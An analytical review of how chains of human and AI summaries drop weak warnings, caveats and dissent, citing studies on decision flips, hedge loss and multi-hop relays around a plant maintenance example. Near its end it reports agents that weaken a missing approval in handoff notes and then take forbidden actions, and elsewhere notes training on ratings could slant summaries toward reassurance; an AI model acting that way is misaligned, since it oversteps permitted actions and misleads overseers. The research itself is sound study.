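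Readers may not notice that two reporting channels share a blind spot, because the channels will usually agree. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2026), a theoretical paper on learners with limited memory, describes an investor who reads several favorable forecasts. The forecasts may agree because the market is strong or because the analysts are echoing one source. These cases look so alike that a learner with little memory may do best to ignore the second possibility and treat the forecasts as independent. A director who receives the same green status rating from the maintenance and safety departments could reasonably make the same assumption.

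All these figures depend on an invented value of 0.8, so experiments on chains of summaries are a better guide to real rates of loss. The director may also overlook a remark that reaches the top, since a second channel means a second report to read.

### When a machine takes over a layer

Many layers exist because managers can read only so much, and a machine can read far more. If one AI layer replaced all four human ones, it would need to keep the remark only 41 percent of the time to match them. A summarizer that kept it 60 percent of the time would be a clear improvement. But if the company adds an AI layer that keeps the remark 80 percent of the time to the four layers it already has, the remark's chance of getting through all five falls to 0.8^5, or 33 percent.

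Two of Downs's half-joking "laws" suggest that layers of reporting may not disappear easily. One is that requests for free services rise until they exhaust the capacity of the agency that provides them. When summaries cost almost nothing, managers may ask for more reports, on more subjects, from more teams. The other is that any attempt to control one complex organization tends to generate another. A company that relies on AI summaries may need staff to check them and write reports on what they find.

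A language model could do the translator's job in the Crémer, Garicano and Prat model. Human translators between engineering and purchasing are scarce because few people learn both codes. A language model is trained on a lot of text in both, so each unit could keep its precise vocabulary and still be understood elsewhere. This seems to be the strongest reason to expect AI layers to pass on warnings that human layers weaken, at least when the terms are common. A word that only one maintenance team uses for a noise that only one pump makes would be harder to translate.

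A model also has no promotion to seek, so it lacks the motive that Downs and Tullock thought most important. But the people who write its inputs still have careers, and a model that reads only the team leader's report cannot restore what the leader left out. The model's own summaries may still be slanted, because managers choose the model and write its instructions, and developers train such models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If people rate reassuring reports higher, training could produce the same slant that ambition does.

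The AI assistant might also displace the routes managers use to correct for bias. Downs argued that redundant channels and ways around the middle ranks look inefficient but are necessary, because they let people at the top check how distorted the official reports are. Some of these routes are informal, such as the lateral networks that *Information and Communications* describes, which sometimes develop when the regular channels fail. At the plant, a director might have lunch with a retired fitter, or ring the engineer because the report seems too tidy. A company looking for savings could easily mistake such contacts for waste, especially once an assistant answers every question in seconds.

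A manager who has worked with a team leader for ten years knows how to interpret his reports. When he calls a problem "minor", it may be minor, while a colleague may use the same word for a serious problem. Small habits of wording help the manager tell who wrote a report and how worried the writer was. A model that rewrites every report in the same style may keep all the stated facts but remove the cues the manager uses to adjust for who wrote them.

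### Readers who cannot attend to everything

The argument so far has assumed that the director would absorb all of the original document, which Webb gives reasons to doubt. He says human observers also filter information, picking out some indicators, ignoring others and comparing what remains with "templates" from past experience. Their errors tend to favor old interpretations. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely". Webb concludes that improving the indicators may help less than better controlling the errors people make in interpreting them.

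Leung shows that ignoring some possibilities can even be the best policy for a learner with limited memory. In his model, a learner receives a long series of signals, records them in a fixed number of memory states, and guesses which state of the world is true. Leung works out an example with three equally likely states of the world and three memory states, where each signal is twice as likely under the state it supports as under either of the others. A learner who tracks all three possibilities, with one memory state for each, guesses right half the time. A learner who ignores the third possibility and uses all the memory to tell the first two apart can get very close to 53 percent. This second learner is right 80 percent of the time when one of the first two states is true, but never when the third is.

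If the three states are a faulty sensor, a dry bearing and a bad seal, a busy director might reasonably ignore the possibility of a bad seal. According to Leung's formulas, ignoring a state helps only while signals are noisy. Once a signal is more than three times as likely under the state it supports as under either of the others, a learner who tracks all three does better.

Leung shows that a learner with scarce memory should ignore states that are sufficiently unlikely, unimportant or hard to distinguish from others. A weak signal often points to a state that is unlikely and hard to distinguish from a harmless one. But that state may also be very important, which is a reason to pay attention to it, so the theory doesn't imply that a sensible director would always overlook it.

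Leung's comparison of two learners supports the opposite prediction, that summaries can reduce what readers miss. One learner stores recent signals in raw form, while the other keeps a running measure of how strongly the evidence favors each possible state of the world. With M memory states and S possible signals, the first can recall only the last log M / log S signals, which is three for 1,000 memory states and ten kinds of signal. The second learner's memory needs depend on the number of possible states of the world, not the variety of signals. Someone who can remember only the last three log entries will probably never connect three warm readings spread over several months. A line such as "three warm readings since the seal change, cause unknown" preserves the connection in little space.

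A director can learn more of what a log contains by reading a summary than by reading the log itself, even when the summary contains less information. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the director's own reading is another lossy step, whether they read the log or the summary. The inequality limits what they can learn either way to what the log contained, but it does not determine which way they learn more.

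Leung's paper is about a single learner and doesn't discuss summaries. The true state in his model also never changes, whereas a bearing that is sound in March can be failing by June. The argument still broadly applies to summaries, because it assumes only that the reader has too little attention and that the summarizer uses that attention well.

### What decides between the two predictions

Suppose a director has a 30 percent chance of noticing the remark about the seal in the full log, and a 90 percent chance if it appears in a one-page summary. If one layer of summarizing has an 80 percent chance of keeping the remark, the director's chance of noticing it is 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9), far better than with the full log. After four such layers the chance falls to 37 percent, and most of the advantage is gone. The four-layer summary is then worse than a phone call to an engineer who would have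 mentioned the seal half the time.

A summary helps when the chance that it keeps a warning, multiplied by the chance that the reader then notices it, exceeds the chance that the reader would notice the warning without the summary. In this example, the summary must keep the warning more than one time in three to help. But a summarizer keeps some kinds of warning more often than others. It might keep 95 percent of warnings worded as alarms and 30 percent of remarks like the engineer's. Its average would look excellent, but it would make the directors slightly less likely to learn about the seal.

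The length of the summary partly determines whether the rate for weak signals is that low. A model can hold far more in working memory than a director can, so Leung's reason for ignoring unlikely possibilities applies less to it. But a one-page limit still forces the model to choose what to leave out. The company could reserve a few lines for unlikely explanations with serious consequences. The summary would then keep more weak signals, but it would also produce more false alarms and have less room for everything else.

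The outcome also depends on whether people keep using the other routes. In the bad case, the summary keeps the remark only 30 percent of the time, so the director notices it there with probability 0.27. If the director still reads the log, and the two chances are independent, the probability of noticing the remark rises from 0.30 with the log alone to 0.49 with both. If the summary replaces the log, the probability falls to 0.27.

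## What a single AI summary leaves out

Tests of real models can replace some of these invented probabilities with measured ones. Researchers typically have a model summarize a document, then check what the summary omits or whether it leads to a different decision than the full document would. The documents are mostly company filings, research papers, medical videos, public comments and hospital notes, so the results apply to a plant's maintenance log only by analogy.

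### Caveats and flipped decisions

The most direct test of decision flips comes from finance. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, all from large American companies. Language models compressed each document into exactly 20 bullets, about 4 or 5 percent of its original length. Two other models each read either the full document or the bullets and estimated how likely the company's shares were to lose more than 5 percent in the next quarter, gain more than 5 percent, or end up in between.

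Each reader judged each text three times, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. The outcome with the highest average counted as the decision. For N documents, the flip rate is

Flip = (1/N) Σ 1[v_c(i) ≠ v_s(i)]

Here v_s(i) is the decision based on source document i, and v_c(i) is the decision based on its compressed version. The bracket equals 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match. If a reader of the full filing puts 50 percent on a loss and 30 percent on the middle outcome, and the summary reverses those figures, that counts as one flip. If the summary only lowers the estimated chance of a loss from 70 to 55 percent, the decision stays the same, so the researchers also measured how far the probabilities moved.

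Models can give different answers when they read the same text twice. Rereading the full source changed the decision for 7.0 percent of filings and 5.7 percent of calls. When the models instead read bullet-point summaries written by GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, under a plain instruction, the decision changed for 31.5 percent of filings and 24.9 percent of calls. Summaries from each of the four summarizing models compared changed more than twice as many decisions as rereading did.

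To find out what the summaries had lost, the researchers used a model to split each document into single facts and label each one as headline, context or boilerplate. Headline facts carried the main investment signal, such as a rise in sales. Context facts, such as a caveat, a comparison or an offsetting cost, affected how to read a headline fact. Context made up 25 percent of the facts in the filings but only 9 percent of those in their summaries. The calls were shorter, and their summaries kept most of the context.

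The researchers then took summaries that had flipped a decision and restored some of the missing facts. For filings, restoring context facts recovered the original decision in 37 percent of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts recovered it in 16 to 19 percent, so extra length alone doesn't explain the gain. For calls, the gap was narrower, at 33 percent versus 19 to 27 percent. Missing context seems to be one cause of the flips, but most flipped decisions stayed flipped even with the context restored.

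The plain instruction probably made the problem worse by requiring the model to put exactly one fact or figure in each bullet and to keep the 20 "most material" facts. "Sales rose 8 percent" and "mostly because one customer ordered early" then need separate bullets, and the model keeps the second only if it ranks among the 20 by itself. A manager who asks for short, single-point bullets creates the same risk of keeping a fact but losing its caveat.

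A flip can also go in either direction, since some of the summarizing models moved readers toward expecting losses and others toward expecting gains. The flip rate therefore doesn't measure how often summaries miss warnings, and the experiment doesn't show that summaries are generally too reassuring. It does show that the choice of summarizer matters, because on average any two of the four models led to the same decision for only about three-quarters of the documents. A company that used different models in two reporting channels might avoid some of the shared blind spots that make a second channel useless.

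A flip isn't always a mistake, because the reader may have misjudged the full document. Lee and colleagues found that plain summaries led to worse forecasts than full documents did in a commercial product that forecasts share returns. Summaries chosen by a more careful method improved a measure of forecast accuracy by 8.3 percent over the full documents. This fits the theoretical argument that a good summary can help a reader who can't make full use of the original. But the paper gives no margin of error for the improvement, and several of its authors work for finance or AI companies.

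The largest limitation is that no people took part as readers. A human analyst might notice that a bullet lacks a comparison and open the filing, or might skim the filing so quickly that the bullets would have been more useful.

### Scope and certainty

Summaries can also lose the words that limit a finding. "The new grease lowered bearing temperature in four pumps over one summer" easily becomes "the new grease lowers bearing temperature". A manager at a hotter plant might act on the shortened version but hesitate over the original.

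Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the originals, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases. Those rates may be out of date because developers have since released many newer models. Within the study, however, newer models tended to do worse than older ones, so it would be risky to assume that the problem has gone away.

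A summary that drops the limits of a finding can exaggerate a warning as well as hide one. "The seal leaked in one pump at high load" might become "the seal leaks", which would get a director's attention. For structural secrecy, it is more worrying when a summary generalizes limited good news, such as by reporting a successful test at one temperature as "the seal passed testing".

A model may put uncertainty into words badly even when it is given that uncertainty as numbers. In Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, nine models received simulated predictions of events such as floods and cancer. For each prediction, they chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The researchers checked whether each model's choices followed the order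 of the numbers. A model lost marks if, for example, it called one event "likely" and a more probable one "unlikely".

The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same input again, but their phrases often didn't match the numbers. They did much worse on certainty than on likelihood. Giving them the exact statistics, so they had nothing left to calculate, didn't solve the problem.

At the plant, "the seal is probably fine" is about likelihood, while "we have only looked at it twice" is about certainty. Weak signals depend heavily on statements about certainty, because the danger is often that people have checked so little. The models were tested on choosing a phrase for a number, which is simpler than summarizing a report, and six of the nine were small. The result is most relevant to a reporting agent that turns sensor readings into prose.

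### Doubts in everyday language

The maintenance engineer wrote "might be the sensor" and "I don't like it". People often express doubt this way in logs and conversation, and a summarizer may treat it as clutter. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, studied what happens to such language in 74 long Japanese YouTube videos. One of the researchers had judged 64 videos false or misleading in a way that could harm viewers' health, and the other 10 medically sound. A model then classified each video from its title, description and some version of its transcript.

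With full transcripts, the model accepted only one of the 64 misleading videos as sound. When it saw summaries instead, it accepted 32.

Conversational hedges, such as "maybe", "kind of" and "I wonder", were about four-fifths less common in the summaries than in the transcripts, as a share of all words. Formal hedges, such as "possibility" and "in some cases", became more common, but this increase was much smaller than the loss of conversational hedges. Words that express certainty also became rarer, so the summaries didn't simply sound more confident. They also used less emotional and social language and more technical and institutional terms. Wake and colleagues suggest that these changes made misleading videos seem more coherent and authoritative.

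Part of the fall from 63 correct detections to 32 may reflect a general drop in suspicion. With full transcripts, the model called 69 of the 74 videos fake, including six of the ten sound ones. It rejected so many videos that it was bound to miss few fakes. With summaries, it wrongly rejected only two of the sound videos but missed 31 more fakes.

The false-alarm figures are very uncertain because they come from only ten sound videos, and the summarizer was a small model from 2024. Still, this experiment comes closer than the financial one to measuring lost warnings, because it counts misses and false alarms separately. The signs of trouble in the videos were spread over whole transcripts, so a more direct test would plant one warning in an otherwise favorable report and count how many summaries keep it.

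### Dissenting views

A summary can describe a group's opinion correctly and still leave out the person who disagrees. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests this with 18 models that summarized public opinions. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They also asked participants whether they thought their view differed from most Americans' views. A model trained on people's ratings scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

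Every summarizer represented these self-described minority views less well than the others. The gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. To check whether group size caused the gaps, the researchers drew random groups in the same proportions as a minority. These differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002. A gap of 0.08 is substantial on this scale, because the best and worst models differed by roughly 0.05 to 0.1 in how well they represented opinions. But the scoring model's judgments correlated only moderately with people's, at about 0.48, so the exact sizes of the gaps are less reliable than their direction.

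The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as one person's claim that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Most models represented these opinions less well too, by 0.03 or 0.04 on average. Fewer than a tenth of the people in either minority were in both. People who felt they were in a minority often wrote hesitantly, even when others had made similar points, while people with unusual arguments often didn't realize their arguments were unusual. The engineer's log entry has both disadvantages, since it is hesitant and makes a connection with the seal that nobody else has made.

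A summary of a public consultation may reasonably give a rare opinion less space than a common one. Proportional space is a poor rule for safety reports, because only one person may have seen the fault. A summary that gives thirty entries equal weight could be fair to all the writers and still make the most important entry easy to miss.

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* that summaries often show agreement where the sources disagree, because a summary has to be coherent even if the sources aren't. In the film reviews they studied, critics openly disagreed about at least one aspect of about 40 percent of films. Some strong models, such as GPT-5, handled the disagreement reasonably well, but smaller or differently trained models did much worse with the same method. A company therefore can't assume that a procedure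 that works with one model will work with a cheaper one.

Their alternative separates the two jobs. A model first extracts each critic's view of the plot, acting and so on. A mathematical rule then finds the overall description that differs least from all the critics' views taken together, and a model puts the result into words. Because the rule is explicit, people can inspect how it handles disagreement. But a safety team would need a different rule, because the best compromise between forty reassuring reports and one worrying report would probably be reassuring.

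### Clinical notes and human summarizers

Few of these experiments compare models with people who do the same job. Medicine has some of the best comparisons, because doctors already write summaries when they hand patients over to colleagues.

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* compares notes written by a model and by physicians, rated on a scale from 1 to 5. The model's notes averaged 4.00 for completeness and the physicians' 4.16. The gap was wider for patient safety, at 4.06 and 4.50. The lowest ratings differed more than these averages suggest. The model's notes received a 2 for completeness in 12 of 150 ratings, compared with 3 of 150 for the physicians' notes.

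Other clinical results favor the models. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for studies of medical summaries, reports that Van Veen and colleagues found model summaries of radiology reports and clinical records comparable to medical experts' in 45 percent of cases and better in 36 percent. The experts' summaries were better in fewer than one case in five.

Average quality is a poor guide to rare but serious omissions. If one note in fifty leaves out a drug allergy and a reviewer scores it 1 for completeness instead of 5, the average across the fifty notes falls by just 0.08, half the gap between the model and the physicians. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* also cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarization, only one of which analyzed the risk to patients from models' errors.

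*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examines individual errors in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits. Reviewers compared the summaries with the original notes and found that the models could write accurate summaries but sometimes invented information or left out clinically relevant facts. On average, a single error had a low potential for harm. That is reassuring for routine notes, but an average can hide more harmful errors, and both models are now several generations old.

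Omissions are also easier to catch in a clinical summary than in a board paper. Medical staff largely agree on what belongs in a handover, such as allergies and current drugs. The next doctor sees the patient within hours and may notice that something is missing. A director who reads about Pump 2 has no agreed list of what the report should contain and will probably never see the pump.

### How a summarizer decides what to drop

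A summarizer with limited space drops whatever it ranks lowest. Lee and colleagues cite work by Trienes and others, which found that what models treat as important matches human judgment only weakly. Caveats are especially likely to rank low. "Might be the sensor" contains little information by itself, and its importance is clear only when someone reads it with the temperature.

AI systems can also treat frequency as a sign of importance. Aghaebe and colleagues point out that many systems prioritize views that appear often, which puts less common opinions at a disadvantage. This can help a routine signal get into the summary if the system notices that the same fault has occurred twelve times, but it makes a weak signal that has occurred only once more likely to be left out.

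Position in the document also affects what a summary leaves out, even though it has nothing to do with importance. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model extracted everything each summary attributed to each speaker, and the researchers measured how closely this matched the original speech. Three experts checked 30 of these extractions and judged 96 percent of them accurate and complete.

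Speakers in the middle of a debate generally fared worst. Summaries by two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, omitted many of them entirely and favored those who spoke near the end. Two of Anthropic's Claude models represented early speakers most accurately. GPT-5 showed much less of this bias. If the same pattern holds for maintenance logs, a summary would be more likely to omit a midweek entry than the same entry on Monday morning.

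The researchers found smaller differences by language and party. The models represented speakers of less widely used languages less accurately, even when working from official English translations, possibly because the translations had already lost some of the original content. Several models also included more of what left-of-center parties had said.

Common measures of summary quality can fail to detect that a summary has left someone out. Cunningham and colleagues invented a short debate among three people about spending money on doughnuts. A summary that left out one speaker scored 0.71 on a widely used similarity measure, while a correct summary in different words scored only 0.62. A company that chose its summarizer by such a score might pick one that stays close to the original wording but leaves out a speaker.

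A summarizer can also miss a warning because the software never gives it the relevant text. Depending on the product and its settings, the model might not receive margin comments, an attached photograph or a linked spreadsheet. The summary won't show that anything is missing unless the system is designed to report what the model read.

Wake and colleagues tested two ways of selecting parts of a transcript before the main model sees them. One retrieved passages that seemed relevant, and the other picked out sentences about medicine or health. The model accepted one of the 64 misleading videos when it had the full transcripts, 14 with the first method, and 9 with the second. In a check of eight videos, the second method found only 192 of 845 relevant sentences, or 23 percent. It hardly changed the style of the text, so the errors probably came mainly from the sentences it left out.

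Even a faithful summary may sound too certain if the model receives only the most confident part of a document. In Thelwall (2026), *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, a model rated how strongly about 14,000 research articles from eight journals stated their main result in different sections. Outside the humanities and social sciences, the claims in the abstract were typically stronger than those in the discussion section, where authors tend to explain their doubts.

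Models often have access to an article's abstract when a paywall blocks the full text. Thelwall used only one model and one publisher and didn't test any summaries, so the study shows a risk but not how often it leads to an error. Company reports have a similar structure, with a confident executive summary at the front and the difficulties further back. If the software passes on only the first few pages, the difficulties may never reach the model.

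### How far better instructions help

Better instructions might have changed these results, so Lee and colleagues also tested an improved version that told the model to keep the comparisons, caveats and offsetting evidence that affect how a reader should interpret a figure. They also tested an audit, in which two models each wrote a summary under the improved instruction. An AI agent then searched the source for passages on which the summaries disagreed and chose the summary that the source supported better.

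| What the readers received | Changed decisions, filings | Changed decisions, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full source again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Summary with the plain instruction | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summary with the improved instruction | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Summary chosen by the audit | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The improved instruction clearly helped on filings, but its gain on calls was small enough to be due to chance. The audit did better than the plain instruction on filings with both readers, but on calls the improvement was statistically clear with only one. The audit wasn't clearly better than the improved instruction alone, which is simpler and needs only one model.

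If we subtract the flips that rereading alone produced, the audit removed about half of the extra flips for filings and a quarter of those for calls. This calculation is rough, because the two kinds of flip may overlap. In a smaller test with 150 documents, longer summaries of 40 bullets still flipped many more decisions than rereading did.

A caveat can disappear even under the improved instruction. On one earnings call, managers at the defense company Lockheed Martin said the possible business from Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield, was too uncertain to quantify. They also warned that they couldn't rule out further problems with older programs. One model's summary called Golden Dome part of "the main new upside" and omitted the warning, while the other model's summary kept both qualifications. The audit chose the second summary here. A reader of that summary reached the same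 neutral judgment as a reader of the full transcript, while a reader of the first predicted gains.

The improved instruction also included exactly what decision the reader was going to make, which someone setting up a weekly maintenance report on thirty pumps usually can't specify in advance.

General requests for good behavior seem to help less. Asking for accuracy didn't stop most models from overgeneralizing in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, though the researchers suggest that lowering the randomness setting may help. Cunningham and colleagues found that telling models to give equal attention to all speakers had no significant effect on the bias toward certain positions in the debate.

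A change of procedure did reduce that bias. The models first summarized each speech separately, using a form with fields for the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments, any proposals and a few quotations. They then combined the forms into one summary, which worked best when they first combined the entries for each field, such as all the positions or all the issues. This procedure adds steps at which information can disappear, but it guarantees that a model processes every speech. It didn't remove the differences between languages or parties.

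A company could also check whether a summary leads to the same decision as the full document, as the commercial forecasting product does. If the decisions differ, the software puts the summary through the audit, and if they still differ, it keeps the original document. But here too the company has to know the decision beforehand, and the comparison depends on how well the model reads the source.

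The maintenance team may find it easier to copy the form used for the parliamentary speeches. The form for each log entry could have fields for whether the fault has happened before, what changed shortly beforehand, what the writer is unsure about, and the writer's own words. The engineer's entry on Pump 2 would fill every field, but an operator who noticed only a strange smell near the pump would leave most of them blank.

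## What happens when summaries are summarized again

The board paper at the chemical plant is a summary of a summary of a summary. By the time the engineer's log entry reaches the directors, several people or models have rewritten it and made it much shorter. Either the shortening or the rewriting could account for a lost warning. The directors need a longer report if the shortening is to blame, or one written straight from the log if the rewriting is.

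### What people lose when they summarize summaries

Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, separated the two causes in an experiment with paid online workers. The experiment used 16 abstracts of medical studies, each about 2,000 characters long. One worker cut an abstract to about 1,000 characters, another cut that summary to 500, and so on down to 64, roughly the length of the supervisor's line about Pump 2. Each step in the chain is a hop. Other workers wrote summaries of the same lengths directly from the abstracts, so any extra loss in the chains must come from the hops.

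The chains did worse than direct summaries of the same length, especially on the most important findings. They stated a study's conclusion correctly less often, and the researchers put the gap at more than 15 percentage points in one part of the paper and about 25 in another. The chains preserved details about the participants better than conclusions. Among the facts that the 64-character summaries kept in full, participant details made up 29 percent in the chains and 14 percent in the direct summaries, while conclusions made up 4 percent in the chains and 13 percent in the direct summaries.

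In one study, for example, coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but the association reversed once the study accounted for smoking and other factors. As successive summaries of the study got shorter, the reversal became harder to follow, and in one chain the last summary contradicted the study.

Workers who did well on a quiz about the topic lost fewer facts when they summarized the abstract itself, but in the chains their knowledge made no clear difference to how many facts remained. An expert late in a chain can do little to recover a detail that someone removed earlier, so a director who used to be an engineer may understand the board paper no better than the other directors do.

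Chains also had an advantage when an early summary was good. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked separately at summaries based on the best version from the previous step. These kept most kinds of facts at least as well as direct summaries did; the exceptions were the conclusion and the main treatment. A clear half-page may be easier to summarize than a page of jargon. However, the workers could not copy and paste and had no professional stake in the result, so the losses in a real company could be quite different.

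### Passing text on without shortening it

A capable model can pass a message through several hops with almost no loss if instructed to keep everything. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, wrote short work briefs with twelve facts each, such as who owned a task, when it was due and what nobody was allowed to do. A model rewrote each brief, a fresh copy rewrote the result, and so on for six hops. With a strong model, at least 97 percent of the facts survived on average in each of the five message formats. A much smaller model kept 61 to 82 percent, depending on the format.

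Zeng used artificial briefs, and the strong model also graded the messages, although a simpler check for matching words gave broadly similar results. Zeng also cites work by Ao and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 percent over five stages. Zeng thinks the difference probably arises because the stages in such systems have to transform the information, not just repeat it.

Faithful relays also preserve mistakes. In chains run by the small model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third hop. The wrong name remained at the end of 83 to 100 percent of chains, depending on the format. No relay could have restored the right name, because it appeared nowhere in the message.

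Errors build up faster in translation, which is a harder task. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back again, up to 100 times. One news item was originally about a truck driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. After 100 round trips through Thai, it was about a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock. Round trips through French distorted texts much less. The two main models were small and are now old, and translation is a poor stand-in for summarizing, so the experiment mostly shows that errors accumulate when each step is difficult for the model.

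Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested how well 19 models edit real documents from 52 professional fields. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, pairs each edit with its reverse. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merges them in date order. A perfect editor would reproduce the original ledger. After 20 edits, three of the strongest models then available (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4) had lost or corrupted an average of 25 percent of the content. Across all 19 models, the average was 50 percent.

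About 80 percent of the damage came from occasional failures that each lowered a document's score by at least a tenth. If the 25 percent loss had been spread evenly over the 20 edits, each edit would have removed about 1.4 percent. Between the large failures, documents often came back almost intact, so a manager who checked the first few edits would probably have found good work and stopped checking.

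Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest ones mostly kept it but got it wrong. The strongest models' errors could be harder to notice, because counting the entries in a log can reveal deletions, but a wrong temperature can look as plausible as the right one.

DELEGATE-52 doesn't require models to decide what matters, so its 25 percent figure doesn't measure how often warnings are lost. The figure may also become outdated quickly. The tested version of OpenAI's GPT-4o preserved only 15 percent of the content after 20 edits, while the tested version of GPT 5.4, which was 16 months newer, preserved 72 percent.

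### When each model picks the important parts

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran the experiment most like a reporting chain. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 pieces of information in it. They instructed Gemini 3.0 Flash to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. Each new copy of the model saw only the previous message. The chain ran for 100 hops, and the researchers repeated it 100 times.

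On average, 8.8 of the 26 pieces survived. The city's name always survived, and sums of money and quantities lasted well. Quotations, percentages, claims and hedges disappeared fastest. Hedges had a half-life of one hop, so about half were gone after a single rewrite. This survival rate is far below the 80 percent per layer that the earlier calculation assumed.

Most of the loss came in the first 20 hops, and the chains then settled at about nine pieces. If each hop had removed a fixed share of what was left, almost nothing would have survived 100 hops. We would expect this leveling off when every layer tends to drop the same kinds of information.

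In the article, a councilman who voted against the plan warns that the timeline is unrealistic and the budget is likely to increase, and he points to a parks project that ran 40 percent over. His warning consists almost entirely of claims, hedges, quotations and percentages, the types of information that disappeared fastest. Someone reading the last message would probably learn the planned budget but not that a councilman expected it to grow.

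Repeated rewriting may not be the main cause of the loss, because the messages also shrank to about 50 words. The final messages had about one piece of marked information for every six words, compared with one for every seven or eight in the original. A single model with a 50-word limit might have dropped the same information, but Ghafouri and Ferrara did not test this.

Models don't always shorten what they pass on. *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024) describes chains of 15 agents told to paraphrase a message. The agents tended to lengthen it, whereas people tend to shorten it. The number of times a message is passed on and the amount it is compressed can therefore vary independently, but few experiments separate their effects.

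| Experiment | What happened at each hop | Change in length | Can it separate hops from compression? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | People shortened a summary | About 2,000 to 64 characters | Yes, by comparison with direct summaries of the same length |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Models translated a text and translated it back | No instruction to shorten | Partly: it tests hops without required compression, but only in translation |
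| Zeng | Models rewrote a brief in full | No instruction to shorten | Partly: it tests hops without required compression |
| Laban and colleagues | Models edited a document and reversed the edit | Original length restored if the edits succeed | Partly: it tests repeated editing without required compression |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara | Models passed on the important parts | 195 to about 50 words | No |

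### Which warnings fade and which hold up

A chain of summaries could also make a warning more alarming. Ghafouri and Ferrara cite research on people that gives reasons to expect either result: expressions of uncertainty fade as people repeat a story, but emotional content spreads more easily. Successive summaries might therefore keep a vivid threat and drop the facts around it, leaving the directors more worried than the engineer was.

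To see which arguments last, Ghafouri and Ferrara gave the model a text with four arguments about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. After 100 hops, the argument about violence on campus kept 29 percent of its key ideas, about the same as when it was passed along alone. The argument about the university's reputation kept 38 percent alone but only 15 percent alongside the others. Most of the key ideas about violence disappeared too, so that argument gained prominence only relative to the less direct concern about reputation.

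In another test, the model passed on an anxious post about starting a new job. Anxiety was still the main emotion in 96 percent of the chains after 100 hops, but the figure fell to 27 percent when the researchers then told the model to share the message with a human reader. More than half of the messages now sounded mainly hopeful. The same final step made almost no difference to the facts in the library article, so a check that only counts facts could miss this kind of change.

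Training may favor encouraging answers to someone changing jobs, and a model might treat a maintenance report differently. The model also wasn't instructed to include risks or bad news. Still, the result is a reason to check the last rewrite before a report reaches the board, even if the earlier ones were faithful.

The chains also changed how certain a text sounded. Ghafouri and Ferrara started with ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hesitant to absolutely certain. All ten ended up sounding moderately confident. Repeated summarizing could therefore make a hesitant warning sound firmer or an emphatic one sound softer.

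The effect of removing a hedge depends on what the writer was unsure about. Removing "may" from "The seal may be failing" would make the sentence more worrying. But the engineer wrote "might be the sensor", which hedges the harmless explanation, so a more confident version would direct attention away from the seal.

These results are consistent with each other if repeated summarizing keeps vivid threats but drops technical caveats. Weak signals are usually more like the caveats. A mention of an explosion at another plant would probably remain after four rounds of summarizing, but "third time since they changed the seal" probably would not. A company could then see many alarms in its reports and wrongly conclude that warnings were getting through. However, the evidence for this pattern relies on AI judges to rate the tone and comes largely from one model, so other models may behave differently.

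### Stop conditions that turn into caveats

A warning can also stay in the text but lose its force. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents that hand work to one another. In one example, an agent notes that nobody has approved sharing a document outside the company. The handoff note describes the missing approval as a formality. The next agent acknowledges the problem and asks to send the document anyway.

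The researchers ran 1,296 such cases, and in all of them the first agent had correctly identified the obstacle. When they passed the obstacle on in its original form, it was never lost or weakened, and the next agent never chose a forbidden action. When a model compressed the record over several stages, the obstacle was lost or weakened in 97 percent of the records, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 32 percent of cases.

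The extra rounds of summarizing were not necessarily the cause, because the model simulated all the stages within one response and the procedures also differed in wording and format. In a separate comparison, even ordinary handoff notes weakened every obstacle. The next agent also had instructions not to stop for a mere caveat, which must have raised the number of forbidden actions.

Sun and colleagues then tested two remedies on a set of damaged notes. Without either one, the next agent chose a forbidden action 85 percent of the time. A prompt to check for authorization cut this to under 2 percent but left the notes as damaged as before, so a company that counted only bad outcomes would have missed the damage.

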